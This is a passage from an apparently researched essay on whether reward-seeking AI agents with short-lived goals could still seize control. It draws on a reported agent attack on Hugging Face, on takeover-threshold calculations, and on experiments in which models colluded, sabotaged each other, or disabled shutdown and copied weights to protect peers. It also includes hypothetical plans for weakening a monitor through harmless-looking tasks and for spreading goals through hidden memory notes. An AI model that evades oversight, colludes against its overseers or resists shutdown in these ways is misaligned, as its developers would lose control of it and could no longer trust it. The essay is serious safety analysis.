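Several academics explained the incident in less dramatic terms. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward argued in July, before the detailed accounts appeared, that the system had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos said that AI models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in an article republished by her university, VUB, complained that talking about AIs as if they were people was hiding serious technical blunders. She thinks OpenAI needs a better reward function, and perhaps an entirely new way of developing agents.

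OpenAI did blunder by giving agents impossible tasks and a shared service that they had already abused, and its staff failed to act on several warnings. But Leech and Fraser point out that the agents' instructions covered one specified test environment, and that most of the attackers knew they had gone beyond it. Woodward's description is also less reassuring than it may seem, because an AI that cheats to reach an assigned goal, without any wish to rebel, is exactly what worries people who argue that bounded goals are dangerous.

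OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In later preliminary experiments, it found that running a model with the instructions and software that accompany its products could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside its task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly ordinary.

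The experiments support OpenAI's view that the setting mattered a great deal, but they don't show that the setting will remain rare. Developers will keep giving persistent agents long tasks without knowing whether they are possible. OpenAI's records also show that training had rewarded cheating and unauthorized communication well before July.

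## How long an episode lasts

The attack on Hugging Face took more than two days, from the first request for help to the break-in. Agents with only an hour each would have found it much harder to organize. Episode length is also the first point on which the three positions differ. People who think bounded goals limit the damage tend to imagine a short episode, such as writing one piece of software. The argument that one episode's reward is motive enough to seize control requires an episode long enough for the attempt to succeed and produce the reward. The indirect routes depend much less on length, since an AI can write a misleading safety report in an afternoon.

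An AI's choices depend on how long it believes its episode is, even if that belief is wrong. If developers will score an agent's work tonight but the agent expects the score in six months, it has a reason to make six-month plans. Redwood Research therefore asks how long AIs think their episodes are when they have the access needed to do serious harm.

### Deployment without a reward

An AI can learn in training to expect a score at the end of its work, but there may be no score once it is deployed. An AI that wants only reward on the current episode may then find nothing that matches what it wants. Redwood Research considers it unclear how such an AI would behave. Developers might resolve this by continuing to train the AI while people use it, which would preserve rewards and episodes. If they don't, there are at least three possibilities.

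The AI might act as if it were still in training. No matter how strong the evidence that it is in deployment, it would consider the most likely way it could still be in training and do whatever would earn reward in that case. Training may favour this behaviour, because an AI that slacks off when it thinks nobody is scoring it will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this incentive may be weak. If training is never as realistic as deployment, an AI can slack off only in deployment without losing any reward in training.

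An AI with this habit would probably expect new episodes to last about as long as similar ones in training. If every coding task in training was scored within an hour, it would have little reason to attempt a takeover that needed a week. It would have much less basis for estimating the length of a job unlike anything in its training, such as managing a data centre for a year.

Alternatively, the AI might treat its whole deployment as one long episode, which Redwood Research thinks would make a takeover much more plausible. Carlsmith notes that developers often choose episodes so that the environment resets between them. An AI that has learned to treat a reset as the end of an episode might treat a deployment without resets as an episode that never ends.

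The remaining possibility is that other motives take over, because some AIs might give reward less weight as they become more confident that nobody is training them. Suppose an AI's desire for reward starts out ten times as strong as its wish to help its users. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that it is in training, and scales its desire for reward down to 2% of its original strength, the wish to help becomes five times as strong as that desire. Such an AI might do better safety research in deployment than a pure reward-seeker would. But if its weaker motive were a desire for long-term power, the same shift would make it more dangerous in deployment than in training.

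### What more time changes

The one-shot calculation ignored the time an attempt to seize control would take. To include it, let an episode have *T* steps, and let honest work earn an average of *h* per step, where 1 is the most that any step can earn. Seizing control takes *k* steps that earn nothing. With probability *p* the attempt succeeds, and the AI earns 1 on every remaining step. Otherwise it earns nothing more. An attempt then pays when

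*p*(*T* − *k*) > *hT*,

which is the same as

*p* > *hT*/(*T* − *k*).

The table shows the chance of success an AI would need if seizing control took 80 steps. The numbers are again invented.

| Steps in the episode | Chance needed if *h* = 0.5 | Chance needed if *h* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 200 | 0.83 | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | Never pays |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

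In a 100-step episode, honest work at *h* = 0.5 earns 50 points, while even an attempt that was certain to succeed would earn only 20, because only 20 steps would remain at full reward. In a 1,000-step episode, honest work earns 500 points and a successful attempt earns 920, so the AI can expect more reward from trying if its chance of success is above about 0.54.

An attempt can increase the AI's expected reward only if the episode has more than *k*/(1 − *h*) steps. That is 160 steps for the AI that earns half the available reward through honest work and 1,600 for the one that earns 95%, so the better an AI does at honest work, the longer the episode must be for an attempt to be worthwhile. A longer episode makes up for the reward lost during the attempt, but the chance of success needed never falls below *h*.

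If nothing can take away the reward an AI has already earned, only the remaining steps matter. An AI with *h* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6 gains from an attempt only while more than 480 steps remain. In a 1,000-step episode, it would stop gaining from an attempt soon after the halfway point, unless its chances had improved by then.

The calculation may make short episodes look safer than they are, because it assumes that the AI gets no reward while it prepares. An AI that could prepare secretly while still doing its job would lose no reward during those 80 steps, so it would gain by attempting a takeover whenever *p* > *h*, even in a 100-step episode. The same is true if the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does for language models, because the AI then only has to gain control before it is scored. Extra time might still raise *p*, but a short episode protects people only if it is too short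 for a takeover to succeed.

Uncertainty about the length can also favour an attempt. In the version with a reward at every step, an AI with *h* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8 might think its episode has either 100 steps or 1,000. Honest work would earn 50 points in the short episode or 500 in the long one, while an attempt would earn an average of 16 or 736. The attempt is the better choice if the AI gives the long episode a probability of more than about 13%, because the long episode offers much more reward. If the AI cared about its share of the available reward instead of the total, the probability would have to be above 59%. An AI that wants as many points as possible may therefore make an attempt even when it thinks a short episode is far more likely.

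### How long the tasks are becoming

Developers want AIs that can do long tasks, and models are getting better at them quickly. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

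If that rate continued, the time horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours after

3.6 × log₂(160/27) ≈ 9 months,

or around August 2027. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's estimates of human time were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move both dates by a little over four months.

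It is also uncertain whether each doubling is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The newest models are far past that range, so this finding can't explain their recent progress. But it is a reason not to assume that going from a day to a month will be as hard as earlier increases of the same proportion.

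Horizons look much shorter on real work inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to later company figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

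*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with METR-style horizons estimated from general capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than METR's rate. So the extrapolated dates may be much too early for ordinary research, where tasks are messier and success is harder to judge.

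### From task length to episode length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. An agent five times as fast as a person would take 32 hours to finish a task that takes a person a working month. That could still be long enough for a takeover, because the *T* in the calculation counts steps, and a fast AI can take many steps in that time.

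A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with several long stages. If each of five stages independently had a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 3% of the time. However, the stages might not be independent. METR reports that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third. A model might therefore carry out one long plan reliably and have no chance at another.

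Long projects do not necessarily need long episodes either. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that very few tasks inherently take a year. One possible exception is working on a single hard mathematical conjecture. Most large software projects seem to her more like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. Manager AIs might divide up a project, give the pieces to other AIs and keep good enough records that none of them has to understand the whole. She doubts that this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

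A year-long project could consist of episodes lasting a few days if developers scored each piece of the work separately. It would be a single episode if they scored every piece by the final result, even if no copy of the AI ran for more than an afternoon. Developers might also assign smaller tasks to keep episodes short.

We can't infer the length of training episodes from models' time horizons. If a model is rewarded only at the end of an episode, the episode lasts as long as developers let the model work before scoring it, which could be minutes or days. In July, OpenAI let many of its agents run for days, but for testing rather than training. The only firm upper limit on an episode's length is the length of the whole training run.

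### Whether long episodes lead to longer goals

Longer episodes might also make AIs more likely to develop beyond-episode goals, which this dispute assumes they lack. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes. If the model is a reward-seeker, it already resembles a schemer in one respect, because it has an incentive to support any attempt to seize the reward process that would bring it reward within the month.

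But a month is still very different from a trillion years. Training could not directly penalize a model for ignoring what happens to distant galaxies in the year five trillion, but it would penalize a model that gave up this month's reward to influence what happens there. Carlsmith points out that this argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong for year-long episodes as for five-minute ones.

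Carlsmith still thinks that long episodes make scheming somewhat more likely. An AI may pursue goals through many separate habits and beliefs, rather than through a general ability that can be pointed at a new target. A schemer would then need the habits and beliefs that help with thinking far ahead. Long episodes would give a model practice in considering distant consequences and make it better at predicting them. Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition that a model that cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes. He admits that he can't justify this, and simplicity doesn't clearly support it, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

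His more concrete reason is that the skill an AI gains from planning for next month would make it more dangerous if it came to care, for some other reason, about what happens after that. Practice at such planning doesn't by itself make an AI care about that later period.

Developers may use short episodes to teach long-term goals, so shorter episodes are not necessarily safer. Suppose a company wants an AI that maximizes the company's profits over the next year. Waiting a year to score each attempt would take far too long. Carlsmith mentions the alternative of building the system from trained components without training the whole on long-term results. Another option is to score the AI's work now by a forecast of its results, like the manager who rewards an agent for the profits she expects next year.

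Rewarding the AI based on good forecasts may teach it to care about profit itself, but evaluators learn less from a forecast than they would from the results. They might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss that it would also do great harm. The AI could then learn a different long-term goal from the one the evaluators wanted, without losing any reward.

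With this method, how far ahead an AI is trained to plan depends on how far ahead its evaluators look. Training on one-day episodes could produce an AI that plans for the next decade. In that respect, scoring a month's work by its actual results may be safer than scoring a day's work by its expected results ten years later.

### Rewards that can change later

An episode may have no clear end if developers can change a reward after giving it. An AI that has learned from such changes could want to raise all its past rewards to the maximum. It could also worry that other AIs would lower its rewards as punishment if they took over without its help. Even an AI with a five-minute task would then have a reason to care who controlled its reward records next year, so keeping tasks short would no longer limit how far ahead it planned.

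How serious this is depends on which reward the AI wants. If it wants a high score at the moment its task ends, later changes to the score don't matter to it. If it wants a high score after all corrections, its episode in effect lasts until the last possible correction. Developers push the AI towards the second goal if they revise scores during training and then train on the revised scores. Otherwise, they put no direct pressure on it to care about revisions, although it could still come to care about them.

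An open-ended episode also doesn't always give an AI a strong motive to hold on to power. Suppose a company audits 5% of old episodes, detects 60% of the cheating in those it audits, and cancels the reward whenever it finds any. An AI that cheated its way to full reward expects to lose 3% of it. Preventing the audit would protect only that 3%, which is a weak reason to hold on to power for months. Fear of punishment by victorious AIs would be a stronger motive, but only for an AI that thought those AIs were likely to win and would punish any that hadn't helped them.

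Choosing among trained models can have a similar effect without changing any scores. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Mark Xu, developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep only the agent that does best in its last game. If an agent can do better in its last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection favours agents that do so, even though every game has its own score. Carlsmith thinks such selection may influence an AI much less than ordinary training within each game does.

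Redwood Research suggests that developers could delete the record of what an AI did while monitoring other AIs, so that nobody could later use it to reward the monitor for letting an attack through. Developers would lose little, because they could run the monitor again on the same material to correct a mistake. Deleting the record would not rule out rewards to simulated copies of the monitor.

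## Whether many copies running at once would act together

A short episode limits what one copy of a model can do, but developers may run a million episodes a day. Small exploits by copies that don't know about one another might add up to a catastrophe. Copies might also work together to do something none of them could do alone, though this is harder to explain if each copy wants reward only for itself.

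### How uncoordinated exploits add up

Suppose a company runs a million episodes a day, and in one of every 100,000 the AI seriously subverts its overseers, perhaps by disabling a monitor to protect its score. The company then has ten serious incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. A limit on what an AI can do in one episode doesn't limit the total number of incidents, because the company can run more episodes.

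If a company runs a million episodes a day and an average of 10 cause incidents, staff who can repair 50 incidents a day will keep up as long as the incidents are independent. The chance of 30 or more on a given day is then about one in four million. But the average would also be 10 if most days had no incidents and, about one day in 1,000, a single cause produced incidents in 1% of episodes. The company would then face 10,000 incidents at once, which would take 200 days to repair. If the incidents also disabled the tools its staff needed for the repairs, it might never recover.

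Repairable harms can become irreversible if too many happen together, or if they damage the same weak point, such as the system that controls access to everything else. Copies of a model are prone to fail together because they have the same weights. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports, for example, that when 30 agents started work on a shared program at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests, making 2.4 million in one run to get 117 jobs accepted.

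Anthropic expects copies to behave less alike in ordinary use, where their contexts differ. The danger is greatest when many copies encounter the same input. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hidden trigger in code used across an entire AI company, which could make many copies misbehave at once.

Safety research is vulnerable in its own way because one decision may depend on a great deal of work. Suppose ten copies review the argument that the next model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million if their errors are independent, but 30% if they all make the same errors. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends monitoring an AI with a different model, preferably from a different family.

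### Why a copy gains by reporting the others

Taking over a company might require hundreds of copies to take risks for one another. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking copy to readily report another if that earns it reward. Even if no copy reported the others, a group of selfish copies would have trouble compensating its helpers and getting every copy to contribute. Redwood Research describes both problems for AIs that care only about their current action, but they apply equally to copies that care only about their own episodes.

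The problem of getting copies to reward their helpers resembles a philosophical puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the traveller will pay once they reach town. Once in town, a selfish traveller gains nothing by paying, so a driver who can predict this leaves the traveller in the desert. Likewise, copies that have seized control of the rewards gain nothing by rewarding the copies that helped them.

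Even if every copy expected to be paid, each would prefer to let the others take the risks. Suppose 100 copies each expect a reward of 0.5 from honest work. Each copy that joins a plot adds half a percentage point to its chance of success, and success brings every copy a reward of 1. But a copy that joins also has a 5% chance of getting caught and receiving nothing. Its expected reward depends on what the other 99 do:

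| This copy's choice | Other 99 join | Other 99 hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Hold back | 0.75 | 0.50 |

All the copies would do better if every copy joined the plot than if none did, but each copy does better by not joining, whatever the others do. If developers guaranteed a reward of 0.9 for reporting the plot, a copy would do even better by reporting it. Large plots are also likely to be reported. If each of the 100 copies independently had only a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about 13%.

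This reasoning assumes that copies have no special loyalty to each other. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently by having ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as software changes. A model was often more lenient when an action appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, this made it five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. But telling a model that the action came from the same model did not by itself have this effect. A copy reviewing another copy's work in a separate conversation is closer to this last case, so shared weights alone may not make it lenient.

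Other experiments have found models protecting each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers told eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, about their past dealings with another AI. Without being instructed to, the models acted to save it from being shut down by disabling shutdown processes, introducing deliberate errors and copying its weights elsewhere. The rate of this behavior reached 99% in some cases and was higher when the other AI had been cooperative. An AI that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this. However, the AI they protected need not have been a copy, so the results suggest a regard for other AIs in general.

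Copies can also treat each other as enemies. Anthropic assigned three copies of one Claude model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. With every model tested, copies assumed the others were deliberately getting in their way and began sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly killed each other's processes and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

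Copies of a model don't automatically side with each other when their tasks conflict, although newer models are better at reaching a truce. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the copies removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

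### When copies share a reward

The argument against cooperation no longer applies if developers give many copies a single reward for their combined work, because the copies then belong to one episode and have the same goal. In the example above, a copy that joins after the other 99 lowers its own expected reward by about 0.035 but raises the others' total by about 0.24, so a copy whose goal is the total reward will join.

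Redwood Research thinks developers could lead copies of an AI to act together by training it during deployment. If they reward each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the AI may come to treat the whole deployment as its episode. Its copies could then cooperate throughout the deployment, although Redwood hopes that separately trained monitors would be unaffected.

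One score for a large project is a poor guide to which actions helped, so developers have a practical reason to score smaller pieces of work. They could reward each copy for its apparent contribution, but the Cooperative AI Foundation expects this to encourage copies to let others do the work and then claim the credit. Some training methods score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Redwood Research points out that this would favour an AI that found a way to sabotage the other attempts.

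Copies of one model may therefore cooperate on one project and compete on the next. Developers can't rely on scoring copies separately to prevent cooperation if the model learned to cooperate when copies shared a score, which may be what happened with the agents in July.

### A cheat that costs nothing to share

A copy that discovers how to fool an evaluator may be able to share the trick without losing anything. An episode reward-seeker would be indifferent to sharing it, so even a slight inclination to help would be enough to make it share. Wijk and colleagues report that in July the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the test.

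Sharing a cheat can reduce the reward of the copy that found it. If wide use might lead developers to discover the cheat before that copy receives its reward, the copy does better to wait until then to share it. If developers score copies relative to each other, sharing also removes the copy's advantage. But once its score is final, an episode reward-seeker can share the cheat without losing any reward.

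*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested how often copies of a model share answers against the rules. Between 2 and 128 copies took the same four-question quiz, and each had notes containing two of the answers. The answers were random numbers, so no model could know them from training. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and didn't mention that other copies were taking the quiz.

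The copies could all write on a public wiki, but the wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to guess a page's exact title to find another copy's answer there. The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer answered correctly after reading the answer on another copy's page.

| Copies | Average of five models | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 34% |
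| 16 | 39% | 3% | 73% |
| 128 | 56% | 13% | 93% |

Much of this increase comes simply from having more copies. Copies of one model tend to choose the same page titles, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that at least one has written the answer on the page another copy reads. The researchers predicted the rate for groups of up to 16 from how copies behaved in pairs, assuming that copies act independently. Their predictions were typically within about 2 percentage points of the actual rate.

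In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what other copies had written. When researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, the share of copies that posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average for groups of each model alone, because the two models favoured different titles.

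The rule against sharing greatly reduced collusion in some models. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded at 55% of opportunities without the rule and never when it was in place. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded in either case. Across 14 models, more capable ones did not collude more.

The experiment shows that copies can find each other without any arrangement and that some will break a rule to help when they lose nothing by helping. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they had something to lose, because the copies that posted answers risked no penalty and could not earn a reward by reporting the others.

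### Payment from a more ambitious copy

If an AI runs a million episodes a day, a motive that arises in one copy per million will appear about once a day. If one copy develops a large, lasting ambition, it could offer the others reward for their help. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that ambitious agents are the most likely to recruit others, because they need more resources than they have. It acknowledges that the agents in July pursued only the modest aim of passing their test.

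An ambitious copy could discourage free-riding by rewarding only the copies that helped. In the 100-copy example, a copy would then expect 0.71 from joining the others and only 0.5 from holding back. The ambitious copy wouldn't need to be a good judge of who had helped. If it rewarded every helper, holding back would become the better choice only if it also rewarded more than about 86% of the free-riders. Redwood Research thinks the ambitious copy's judgements might be quite flawed, so some free-riding would remain.

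The other copies also need to believe that they will be rewarded. Because rewarding them would take so few resources, Redwood Research thinks that caring about them slightly, or having a habit of keeping bargains that benefit everyone, would be enough to overcome the hitchhiker problem.

Even copies sure of their reward would prefer a guaranteed 0.9 for reporting the plot to an expected 0.71 for joining it, as long as developers could recognize a true report.

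### Copies that expect their choices to match

Two copies with the same weights and instructions will often make the same choice, so a copy might reason that if it joins a plot, the others will too. Whether this is a good reason to join is disputed in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so the copy should hold back. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should treat its choice as evidence of what the others will do.

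In the 100-copy example, suppose there is a probability *q* that the other 99 copies all make the same choice as this one, and that otherwise they all make the opposite choice. Under evidential decision theory, the copy should join if

0.71*q* + 0.48(1 − *q*) > 0.50*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 0.56. Copies that are only moderately confident of matching would therefore all join without any promises or threats. Redwood Research says that reinforcement learning should in theory favour causal decision theory, because it reinforces an action for its effect on that action's own reward. But training may not shape an AI's reasoning so precisely.

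Similar choices don't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic had copies play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone betrays. The copies could talk to each other and settled on the same strategy, but they all betrayed each other at the same time and got poor results.

In another Anthropic experiment, between three and eight agents sold goods that had cost them all the same, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. Cooperating this way doesn't require reasoning about matching choices, because a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to cut their prices in the next round. Copies working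 on separate, short episodes may never interact again, so they have less reason to cooperate this way.

Tan and colleagues came closer to testing whether copies cooperate because they know they are copies. They told some Gemma copies that other instances of the same agent were taking the quiz, and told others that "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions were taking it. The second wording increased collusion by 18 percentage points in groups of four and 11 points in groups of eight, but made no clear difference in groups of 16 or more.

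In another test, with groups of four, the second wording raised the share of copies that posted an answer by 21 percentage points when it gave the true group size, but by only about 5 points when it said there were 64 copies. If the copies had been reasoning that their choices matched, a larger group should have given them more reason to help. They also had to reply in a fixed format with only a page title, a note or a number, which left little room for such reasoning. The wording probably raised the share for some other reason.

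### What copies can achieve together

Copies that are willing to cooperate also have to be good at it. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 for separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half its discoveries were in places the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the areas both covered, the two methods were about equally efficient at finding flaws.

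Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. In larger groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often failed to combine their changes into one program. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem by mostly working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still combined most of their changes, but their games were bad, as were every other group's.

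Groups were also poor at pooling what they knew. In 400 trials per model, four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

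Agents would need to combine their knowledge and work much more for a takeover than for a search for flaws. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that their ability to do this can improve quickly. Agents already kept a joint project going for days in July, on a problem that let many of them follow separate leads at once.

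## Whether memory turns short-lived goals into lasting ones

Copies of an AI that never run at the same time can still affect one another if they share a memory. This memory could be a file of notes that every new session loads, a company's code, or its chat channels. According to Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), developers are likely to give AIs long-term memory because it is useful, for example to an AI working in a large codebase that earlier copies wrote.

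Memory could make an AI with short-lived goals more dangerous in two ways. It can carry a plan from one episode to the next while each agent still pursues only its own score. It can also change the goals of later agents, so that an AI whose goals at first ended with each episode comes to have goals that extend beyond it.

### Work that outlasts the agents doing it

An agent can leave useful work behind without caring what happens to that work. It might write notes because it will use them later, because developers told it to, or because training rewarded the habit. In July, messages between agents kept a project going after the agents that started it had stopped running.

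Suppose a cheat depends on three discoveries, which agents can make in any order, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of making all three. If 20 agents share nothing, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about 2%. If they all write down what they find, the chance that their notes end up containing all three is about 68%, even if each agent wants nothing except its own score.

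Short episodes also give less protection when an AI can build on earlier agents' work. In the earlier calculation, seizing control took 80 steps, and an AI that earned half the available reward through honest work could gain from an attempt only if its episode had more than 160 steps. If earlier agents had already done 70 of the 80 steps, an episode of just over 20 steps would be long enough.

However, an agent that gains nothing from a project's later success has little reason to protect it. It might use a cheat clumsily and alert the developers, or report the cheat for a reward. Agents will therefore mostly accumulate work that each had its own reason to do, such as finding out how an evaluator operates.

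Later agents might also finish a plan that they don't understand. The essay *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes a hypothetical AI that wants to weaken a monitor and leaves a list of small jobs in a shared codebase. The jobs look harmless individually. For example, one switches the monitor to a slightly weaker model and another rewords its instructions. An agent that earns reward for completing jobs on the list could do one without knowing their combined effect, so only the AI that wrote the list needs to care what happens after its own episode.

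### How one ambitious copy could change the rest

Mallen of Redwood Research makes an "instability" argument that an AI's short-lived goals might not survive a long deployment. The argument starts with a single copy adopting an ambitious, long-term goal, which could happen by chance if enough copies are running. A very large task might also lead a copy to see wide influence as part of its job. A copy that had covered up one problem might have to conceal the cover-up as well, until it had a lot to lose if discovered. Or a copy might realize that nobody was scoring it and start to reflect on what to pursue instead of reward, with unpredictable results.

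Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more copies working towards it, so this copy has a reason to spread its goal. It could do so through memory files, chat channels or shared code. If developers keep training the AI while it is in use, it could try to influence that training. It might also start unmonitored copies of itself and use them to alter the instructions that other copies receive.

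By contrast, a copy whose only goal is today's score has no reason to spread that goal to tomorrow's copies, or to stop another copy from spreading a different one. Mallen concludes that long-term goals are somewhat likely to prevail, even if they are very rare at first.

In Redwood's 2025 example, an AI dislikes how its company treats AIs. It usually reacts harmlessly by replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. But occasionally it leaves later copies a note, in a memory bank that people can't read, urging them to improve matters. This concern might eventually become strong enough for the AI to try to take over the company by secretly corrupting the data used to train future models.

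Whether a rare goal spreads depends on how many copies encounter it and how many of those adopt it. Suppose a copy with an ambitious goal leaves a note that 20 later copies read. If each reader has a 4% chance of adopting the goal and leaving a similar note, each affected copy passes the goal to an average of 0.8 others, and the goal dies out after affecting about five copies. At 6%, the average is 1.2, and the thirtieth generation would contain about 237 affected copies. If every session loads the same memory file, a single note could have hundreds of readers, and the goal could spread with an even smaller chance of adoption.

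Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future. But it considers this quite unlikely for the models of its time, which were unreliable, bad at hiding what they did and poor at long-term planning. Its main real example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread among copies through public posts, but it isn't an example of an ambitious goal displacing a modest one, and people noticed it very quickly.

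### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks after training

A smaller change could also be dangerous. If an AI went from wanting reward on the current episode to wanting it on every episode, all its copies would share a goal. The Redwood essay mentioned earlier estimates how likely training is to produce each kind of reward-seeker.

AIs learn from text that refers to a model by a single name, and developers try to give each model a consistent character. Early in training, an AI might therefore think of every copy of the model as itself and want reward for all of them. If episodes never affect one another, this AI has few opportunities to act on its wider goal, so training may do little to remove that goal. There is weak evidence that such goals can arise. Researchers built a model to cheat, then asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating. It tried to weaken the tool, even though nobody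 would use the tool on that episode.

When episodes interact, training can discourage an AI from wanting reward on future tasks. For example, developers might give an AI a separate reward for confessing to cheating on the task it has just finished. An AI that wants future reward may keep quiet so that developers don't repair the flaw it exploited, but it then earns less of the reward for confessing. It also loses reward on its current task if it spends time trying to make later tasks easier.

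The AI could respond by hiding its wider goal until training ends. It might then be more likely than an episode reward-seeker to pass the developers' tests, because it would benefit from being deployed. But according to the essay, AIs probably won't hide such a goal very well in the near future. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips knows that it can't do so during training, whereas one that wants reward on other episodes will often see chances to get some and may give itself away by taking them. Training would also have to change the AI very little to turn its desire for reward on every episode into a desire for reward on the current one.

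The essay estimates a 55% chance that a reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, a 20% chance that it also wants reward in other episodes but doesn't protect that wider goal from training, and a 25% chance that it has the wider goal and protects it. These figures are informed guesses, and they assume that the AI is a reward-seeker. They also describe the AI's goals at the end of training, which may change later. A slight interest in reward on other episodes would rarely change what an AI does on the current one, so the AI has little reason to resist it. Notes from other copies might strengthen that interest.

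### How selection can favour a longer view

Developers can also extend an AI's horizon by accident when they select among several learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, the 2020 study of agents that could take a reward or give a larger one to their successors, showed this. Krueger and colleagues trained a population of short-sighted learners side by side, while a program regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The learners took the reward when none were replaced, but with replacement they often learned to give the larger one to their successors, especially in large populations with frequent replacements.

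Learners that habitually gave to their later selves had usually just benefited from their own earlier giving, so they tended to score well when the program compared them, and the program copied them. In another simulation, a news service learned to predict what readers would click. Adding this kind of selection made the predictions more accurate, but also made readers' interests change faster and further, and altered which kinds of reader used the service.

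The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's gift went to a different learner. This brought giving close to its usual low level in most cases, although some small populations still gave as often as 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in the news simulation.

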